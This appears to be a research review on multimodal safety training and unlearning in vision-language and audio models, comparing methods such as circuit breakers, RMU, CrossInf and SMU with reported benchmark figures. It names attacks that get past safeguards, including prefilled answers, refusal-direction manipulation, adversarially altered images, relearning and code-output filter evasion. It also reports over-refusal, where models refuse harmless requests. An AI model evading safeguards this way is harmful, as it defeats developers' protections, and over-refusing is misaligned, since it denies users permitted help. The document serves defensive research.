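Safety training that mixes text with images and sound seems the best choice on this evidence, provided that it also covers the kinds of answer users can request. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful questions about images, then asked it to answer such questions by drawing a box around the relevant object. When all the training refusals were for questions answered in words, refusals of the box requests fell from 9.7 to 1.8 percent on one test and from 15.0 percent to zero on another.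 When all were for box requests, the model refused more than 90 percent of both kinds of request on these tests, but it also refused 55.0 percent of harmless requests on MOSSBench, up from 15.3 percent. When the training refusals included both kinds, the model refused 24.7 percent of the harmless requests and still refused more than 90 percent of the harmful ones.

### Training on speech

Developers have mostly made safety data for sound by turning written data into speech. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) found no alignment dataset made for audio models, so for *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* they used a speech synthesizer to read out questions from a text collection. They paired 700 harmful questions with harmless versions in similar words. For example, "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" became a question about teaching the dog to befriend cats.

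In three generations of Qwen audio models, training on the matched harmless questions lowered over-refusal by an average of 6.2 percentage points compared with training on other harmless questions, at similar levels of safety. Matching the questions is the audio equivalent of pairing one question with two images, except that the words change and the voice doesn't matter.

Yang and colleagues then trained the models' internal representations instead of their answers. They computed a vector from harmful questions the models refused and harmless ones they answered, keeping only the components that made "I" (as in "I'm sorry") a more likely first word. Training moved the representations of harmful questions along this vector and those of harmless questions in the opposite direction. Over-refusal was only 0.9 points higher than in the original models, and safety was similar to or better than with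 ordinary fine-tuning.

Synthetic readings of written questions don't cover the cues in voices and surroundings that models often ignored in VoxSafeBench. Such cues can also make a request safe. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests audio models for over-refusal, includes speech that sounds harmful until background sounds reveal an emergency response.

### Tests of commercial models

Outside tests show that safety is also uneven in proprietary models. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93.6 percent of one set of harmful requests when asked to answer in words and 74.1 percent when asked to mark something in the image. On requests about robots, the figures were 86.0 and 39.6 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused less than 8 percent of the marking requests on each of the three tests. Both models ran without reasoning, and newer versions have since appeared.

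These figures distinguish two kinds of answer to the same image, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a model is safer with text, images or speech as input. They also can't tell from the figures which training data caused the gap. To compare the safety training choices in commercial models, researchers would need refusal rates for matched harmful and harmless requests in each input form, and the share of each form in the safety training.

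## Whether safety interventions should act on shared representations

Collecting training examples for every kind of input is laborious, and some harmful images are illegal to possess. If text, images and sound all lead to the same internal state, developers could avoid much of this work by changing that state. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Every route to the fact or behavior passes through a common internal state.
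2. Developers can find that state with the data they have.
3. Changing it removes access by every route, and not only the last step that puts the answer into words.
4. The change spares what the model should keep.

All four are hard to satisfy at once. A shared state is easiest to find close to the output, because the model is about to produce the same words there whatever the input was. But a change at that point may suppress the output without removing the knowledge behind it.

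### What the routes have in common

Text and image inputs to a vision-language model share a route in the weak sense that the same backbone generates every answer. Within that backbone, a typed name and a photograph may still use different weights or produce different internal states.

The evidence is mostly against facts having a representation shared across modalities. In UNLINK-VL, models that had unlearned a fact from text could usually still state it when shown a picture. Chew and colleagues used RMU, which acts directly on representations, to unlearn what Qwen3-VL knew from images, but this barely affected its answers to typed questions. The evidence for a shared representation is stronger for refusals, because the MARS experiments found that a direction computed from text also separates harmful images from harmless ones.

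Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, look for shared internal states when the model writes its answer instead of when it reads the request. They argue that an attacker can phrase a harmful request in countless ways, but the model has to pass through much the same states to write the harmful answer. Developers would then need examples of harmful answers but wouldn't have to foresee every attack.

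This is more convincing for long answers than for short ones. Instructions for making a weapon are hundreds of tokens long, and the model has to represent the subject throughout. A birthplace takes two or three tokens, so the state just before the model writes "West Reading" may be the only one that every question about it must share. The model also needs that state for harmless questions about towns in Pennsylvania.

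### Finding where to intervene

Balaji and colleagues tested which part of a model has to change for refusals to carry over from image-and-text jailbreaks to typed questions. They trained only the encoder, only the connector that links it to the backbone, only the backbone, or both the connector and the backbone. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe.

| Part trained | LLaVA: with image | LLaVA: typed | InstructBLIP: with image | InstructBLIP: typed | IDEFICS: with image | IDEFICS: typed |
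|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 36.1 | 26.9 | 15.3 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| Encoder | 45.7 | 36.1 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 23.9 | 31.9 |
| Connecting part | 36.3 | 36.1 | 38.0 | 27.8 | 6.5 | 31.9 |
| Backbone | 1.9 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| Connecting part and backbone | 2.1 | 11.1 | 42.0 | 31.9 | 4.5 | 18.1 |

Training the encoder or the connecting part alone never made typed questions safer, while training the language model backbone did so in all three models. Balaji and colleagues conclude that the harmful behavior is represented in the language model. In LLaVA and IDEFICS, however, a typed question without an image doesn't use the encoder or the connecting part, so training them can't affect the answer, and the rates are exactly the same as before training. The test shows that a change covering both typed and pictured requests would have to be made in the backbone, but it doesn't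 show that the two kinds of request share an internal state there.

Testing a model in only one modality can be misleading. Training only the connecting layers of IDEFICS cut its unsafe answers to image requests from 28.5 to 6.5 percent but did not reduce its unsafe answers to typed requests.

Training more parts didn't reliably help either. It improved transfer slightly in LLaVA and made it worse in IDEFICS. In InstructBLIP, the unlearning failed even on image requests. Balaji and colleagues write that training InstructBLIP's backbone with or without the connecting part gave identical results, but the figures they report for the two setups differ.

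The backbone has billions of weights, so they also developed a method, CrossInf, to narrow the search. It divides the model into blocks, each consisting of one kind of weight matrix in one layer, and estimates how much each block links the two modalities. For this it uses influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example more weight would change the model's loss on another example. The score of block $b$ is

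$$S^{(b)}=\sum_{i,j}\left|\mathrm{IF}_b[i,j]\right|,\qquad \mathrm{IF}_b=-G_{\text{cross}}\,C^{-1}\,G_f^{\top}$$

Each row of $G_f$ holds two numbers for one forget-set example, the sizes of the loss gradients for LoRA's matrices $A$ and $B$ in that block. $G_{\text{cross}}$ holds the same numbers for a small probe set in the other modality, and $C$ adjusts for the usual size of the forget-set gradients. CrossInf then runs the same unlearning as before but trains only the highest-scoring blocks. In the main tests, it trained 50 percent of the blocks in LLaVA and 30 percent in the other two models.

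The scoring used 100 forget examples and 50 probe examples and took less than two minutes. CrossInf needs the probe examples to rank the blocks, although the model never trains on them. They are easy to write as text questions but can be hard to get when they have to be harmful images.

The next table compares ordinary unlearning with CrossInf. The typed questions test models that unlearned from images, and the varied pictures of text test models that unlearned from text. Each figure is the percentage of attacks counted as successful.

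| Model | Typed questions: Llama Guard | Typed questions: string matching | Pictures of text: Llama Guard | Pictures of text: string matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 13.9 → 1.4 | 40.3 → 43.1 | 16.3 → 0.0 | 69.2 → 47.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.8 → 0.0 | 3.1 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 0.0 | 57.7 → 13.5 |
| IDEFICS | 9.7 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 27.8 | 39.4 → 0.0 | 64.4 → 3.8 |

Llama Guard rated almost no answers unsafe after CrossInf. String matching gives higher attack success rates, partly because it counts useless text as a successful attack. But Llama Guard can miss harmful answers, such as one in which LLaVA suggested poisons for a murder mystery, which all three human raters marked unsafe. The results for pictures of text also use the share of blocks that worked best on those same pictures, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

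CrossInf did less damage than ordinary unlearning in one case. IDEFICS's accuracy on general questions about images fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent with ordinary unlearning but rose to 31.7 percent with CrossInf.

It is less clear that CrossInf works by finding shared representations. Training fewer blocks makes the change smaller, which could help by itself. A comparison with randomly chosen blocks would show whether the ranking matters. The score also uses the sizes of the gradients but ignores their directions, so a block can score highly because text and images both affect it strongly, even if they would change it in unrelated ways.

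For refusals, developers can find a useful state with little more than text. MARS needed only typed requests and randomly colored images. Balaji and colleagues didn't test CrossInf on facts. Many different requests help to reveal the refusal direction, but a fact has no equivalent direction.

### Lost access or a changed last step

To see what unlearning had changed inside the models, Balaji and colleagues compared activations before and after it. They used 100 inputs of each of four kinds: harmful text, harmful images, safe text and safe images. Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is

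$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Each row of $X$ is the activation for one input before unlearning, and the same row of $Y$ is that input's activation afterward. Both have the average over all inputs subtracted. A score of 1 means the inputs are still arranged the same way relative to one another.

The CKA scores stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and dropped in the last ones, where training had also changed the weights most. In five of six combinations of model and training modality, refusals transferred better when the representations of the other modality had changed more. The exception was LLaVA trained on text, which went from refusing few FigStep images to refusing nearly all, even though the CKA score for harmful images was still 0.95. Balaji and colleagues infer that the training moved a boundary near the output between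 answering and refusing, and barely changed the image representations.

CKA can't detect unlearning that adds the same refusal vector to the activation of every harmful image. CKA subtracts the average activation before comparing, which removes the added vector, so the score would stay at exactly 1. The result for LLaVA is therefore as consistent with a shift along the refusal direction as with a moved boundary. In both cases, the model still distinguishes the images from one another much as before, which suggests that it learned to refuse while keeping most of what it knew.

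Zou and colleagues tried to interfere with the harmful answer itself. Their method, representation rerouting, trains a copy of the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. If $h$ is an activation in the original model and $h'$ the same activation in the copy, the loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\max\left(0,\cos(h_s,h_s')\right)+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\|h_r-h_r'\|_2$$

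The subscript $s$ marks harmful text, and $r$ marks text on which the model should behave as before. The first term is zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. This change in activation should disrupt a harmful answer when the model starts to produce one, which is why the method is called a circuit breaker.

Two of their attacks on text models test whether the protection is more than a refusal at the start of the answer. In one, the attacker writes the first words of a cooperative answer and lets the model continue. The training reduced Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful requests under this attack from 84.9 to 3.3 percent. In the other, the attacker manipulates the model's refusal direction, and compliance fell from 91.2 to 8.7 percent. Ordinary refusal training gives little protection against either attack, so this method does seem to affect more than the opening refusal.

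They also tested it on images with LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, training small additions to three layers of the backbone and freezing the encoder and projector. They then labeled the model's answers to 133 harmful image-and-text requests by hand. Compliance fell from 77.4 to 2.3 percent with the original images, and from 91.0 to 14.3 percent with images altered numerically to make the model comply. When given a written safety instruction instead, the model complied with 12.0 percent of requests with the original images and 96.2 percent with the altered ones. General ability, measured by MMMU, hardly changed, falling from 34.7 to 34.2 percent.

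This test doesn't show that protection carries over from text to images, because half of the training steps used image examples. But those examples were easy to make. Zou and colleagues took ordinary photographs from a public collection, had one model describe them, and had another write harmful questions and answers based on the descriptions. A developer can therefore train on images without collecting harmful images, at least when the harm can be expressed in the accompanying text.

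### How well representation misdirection lasts

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is slightly older and aims at knowledge rather than behavior. In its loss, $u$ is the random vector and the second term holds activations on the retain set in place:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|h_f'-c\,u\|_2^2+\alpha\,\|h_r'-h_r\|_2^2$$

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach along with a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security. An early version, called CUT, pushed activations toward those of a novice in the subject instead of a random vector. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, CUT lowered accuracy from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent on the computer ones. Guessing gives 25 percent. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations did only slightly better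 than chance at picking the right answers, which suggests that the knowledge was not easy to recover from those activations.

Later studies of text models disagree about how much RMU removes. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found it harder to extract hazardous knowledge from RMU models than from NPO models. RMU also did less damage to untargeted chemistry knowledge. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set. The NPO models then recovered the least of the forgotten material, while the RMU models recovered more, especially when the unlearning had used ordinary weight updates.

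*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) measured how much forgotten knowledge RMU models recovered when they were retrained on the targeted material or fine-tuned on harmless instructions. Adding a training stage after RMU reduced the recovery in both cases. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also improved on RMU, by changing minor components of the representations. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) says that two related methods may not truly erase knowledge, since retraining and targeted attacks can bring it back.

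*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that a method's resistance to retraining on the forgotten subject can differ greatly from its resistance to fine-tuning on other subjects, so one durability test can't replace the other. Fast relearning also doesn't prove that the knowledge survived. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a case in which a model that never saw the excluded data can still learn it in a single training step. Because these studies worked with text, they don't show whether a picture or recording would recover what RMU had hidden.

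### The cost to other abilities

CUT lowered Zephyr's overall accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only slightly, from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. But accuracy fell sharply in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the ones removed. Circuit breakers made Llama-3 refuse 6.2 percent of a set of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2 percent.

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, try to limit such damage by training the backbone on text while judging the result in the complete model. They first confirmed the underlying problem: a backbone that had unlearned its target from text often gave the right answer again once they put it back into the vision-language model and added an image. Their method, SMU, has two loops. The inner loop starts from weights $\theta_0$ and takes $K$ unlearning steps with text only:

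$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta_k)$$

The outer loop puts the resulting backbone back into the vision-language model and measures forgetting and retention there, including on questions with images. It then adjusts the starting weights so that the same text-only steps would have led to a better result:

$$\theta_0\leftarrow\theta_0-\beta\,\frac{d}{d\theta_0}\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}(\theta_K)$$

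SMU repeats this with varied targets to find starting weights from which training on text also has the right effect on images. It does not search for a shared state. The preparation requires image data, but when a new removal request arrives, the developer starts from the prepared weights and needs only text.

Liu, Duan and colleagues tested SMU on two collections of memes. They made models forget one cluster and compared SMU with methods that train through the complete model. The table gives accuracy in percent when the model is given the image. "New" memes were not in the training data.

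| Model and collection | Method | Forgotten memes | Retained memes | New memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Hateful Memes | SMU | 20.8 | 72.3 | 65.2 |
| | Gradient difference | 0.9 | 31.2 | 40.2 |
| | RMU | 70.1 | 65.1 | 64.2 |
| InternVL3-8B, Hateful Memes | SMU | 18.2 | 83.4 | 74.1 |
| | Gradient difference | 64.1 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| | RMU | 77.1 | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, COVID memes | SMU | 2.6 | 81.0 | 68.6 |
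| | Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | RMU | 2.6 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| InternVL3-8B, COVID memes | SMU | 8.4 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| | Gradient difference | 8.6 | 23.0 | 18.6 |
| | RMU | 10.0 | 27.9 | 22.3 |

In all four cases, SMU struck the best balance between removing knowledge of the targeted memes and preserving the model's answers about the rest. The other methods either removed little of that knowledge or made the other answers worse. SMU also worked on most new targets, but with the COVID memes, Qwen's accuracy on the items it was meant to forget rose when it saw the images.

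Memes in the Hateful Memes collection are either hateful or not, so a model that had really forgotten them would guess and be right about half the time. A model that scores 18 to 21 percent on the forgotten memes has learned to give the wrong label. The retained and new memes come from the same collections as the forgotten ones, so the results show little about how much unlearning harms unrelated abilities.

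MIP-Editor, the method in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), changes far fewer weights. It picks the neurons in each layer that contribute most to the answers about the forget set, once for text in the language model and once for images in the vision part. It sets these neurons to zero and then retrains only them, with a form of RMU on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. The table shows percent accuracy on MLLMU-Bench before and after unlearning.

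| Model | Forgotten people, image | Retained people, image | Forgotten people, text | Retained people, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.2 → 4.8 | 37.7 → 58.2 | 49.6 → 9.6 | 47.2 → 36.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.8 → 38.4 | 51.6 → 47.2 | 50.4 → 36.8 | 52.6 → 47.3 |

The Qwen model lost most of its right answers in both modalities, but its accuracy on text questions about people it should have remembered also fell by about ten points. Its accuracy on image questions about those people rose, presumably because the retraining taught the model more about them. On CLEAR, the loss of retained knowledge was much larger, with Qwen's image accuracy on the retained authors falling from 73.4 to 24.1 percent. The 4.8 percent score has the same problem as SMU's low scores.

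The MIP-Editor results are also evidence against a single shared state. When Li, Li and colleagues edited only the text neurons of the Qwen model, its accuracy on questions about the people it was meant to forget was still 36.0 percent with images and 41.6 percent with text. Editing only the image neurons left accuracy at 32.0 percent with images and had no effect on text. The method needed both edits. But the text edit was weak even on text questions, so it may have transferred poorly to images partly because it was too small.

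*VL-Eraser* moves the unwanted knowledge into LoRA adapters and then deletes the adapters, which avoids having to search for the right weights. According to its analysis, ordinary unlearning disrupts the alignment between images and text, and so leaves forgetting incomplete.

### Other ways to cover every route

The simplest alternative is to train on forget data in every modality. This doesn't require a shared representation or knowing where the model stores a fact, but it covers only the kinds of request in the data, and may not work well even for those. In the PULSE experiment, a model trained on equal numbers of text and image questions kept far more right answers in text than on images, and gradient difference with image data ruined Qwen's answers about every COVID meme.

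A vision-language model always answers in words, so a single filter on its answers can cover requests that are typed, spoken or shown in an image. The filter also leaves the model's abilities unchanged. However, Llama Guard missed about half of the answers that human raters judged unsafe in data collected by Balaji and colleagues, and an attacker can evade a filter by asking for the answer in code. Filters are also poorly suited to blocking single facts. A filter that blocks "West Reading" to hide the singer's birthplace would also block every harmless mention of the town.

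Zou and colleagues tested a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its words. It checks each token as the model writes it and stops the answer if it detects harm. Averaged over five test conditions, Llama-3 complied with 32.6 percent of harmful requests without protection, 6.8 percent with the classifier and 3.1 percent with circuit breakers, at the same rate of refusing ordinary requests. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, and one who did might succeed more often. Still, developers can get much of the benefit of shared representations by monitoring them, without the risk of damaging the model.

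Input filters must handle each modality separately. *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* describes one for private facts that leaves the model's weights frozen. A classifier decides whether an image shows someone whose data the model should protect. If so, a second small network, trained to make the model refuse private questions and answer the others, alters the image vectors that receive the least attention from the question. The model can then withhold a person's medical record but still state their occupation, which would not be possible if the filter just blocked the face. But a typed question that names the person bypasses both networks, so the method protects private facts only when the question comes with an image.

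A system could also turn images and recordings into text before checking them. This should work well for transcribed requests, since little is lost when a program reads a picture of text or transcribes speech. For depicted requests, it depends on whether the description includes the dangerous detail, as in "a man assembling a rifle" rather than "a man holding a tool." For composed requests, the description and the user's words have to be checked together. VoxSafeBench gives some reason for optimism, because Gemini 3 Pro mostly responded safely to a child's request once a transcript stated that the speaker was a child.

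Converting the image to text only for the safety check would not stop the model from revealing unlearned facts, because it would still receive the photograph. If the system replaced the photograph with the description "Taylor Swift", the whole question would be in text, where text-based unlearning works better. But the model would lose any visual detail the description left out.

Leaving hazardous material out of pretraining keeps the model from acquiring the knowledge, so no text, image or sound can retrieve it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes such filtering as a safeguard for models whose weights are public. The filter has to cover diagrams, videos and recordings as well as text, or the model may learn from one what developers removed from another. Filtering can't handle removal requests that arrive after training. Li, Pan and colleagues note that users can also put the knowledge back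 by fine-tuning, and the constructed case of one-step relearning shows that exclusion alone can't guarantee that this will be slow. They suggest that a company give the public an unlearned model and let approved virologists or security researchers use the original. Unlearning makes this possible without pretraining two models.

### Where the argument works

The argument for acting on shared representations is strongest when the goal is to refuse harmful requests that arrive as pictures of text or as speech. These requests contain the same words as typed ones, so training on text reaches the part of the backbone that processes them. The training may change only the last step, but this matters little for refusal if users can't alter the weights. The developer still has to check that the model doesn't start refusing harmless images.

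When only a picture or sound reveals the harm, the shared signal is present but often too weak on its own to make the model refuse. Developers can strengthen it, but training on text alone is not enough. The circuit-breaker experiments suggest that ordinary photographs paired with harmful text can supply some of the image data needed.

For individual facts, the argument's first premise fails on present evidence. Models seem to use partly different components to answer text and image questions, and the methods that reduced both kinds of answer used both kinds of training data. If the aim is only to stop a model from recognizing a face, acting on a shared representation would be a mistake even if it worked, because the model would also lose biographical facts it should keep.

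It is harder to say whether interventions should act on shared representations for broad fields of hazardous knowledge, such as the weapons-related biology in WMDP. A model writing a long technical answer probably passes through many of the same internal states whether or not the question included a diagram, which favors acting on those representations. But the main evidence for RMU comes from typed multiple-choice questions. A direct test would be to unlearn the subject from text and then ask the model about laboratory photographs and diagrams.
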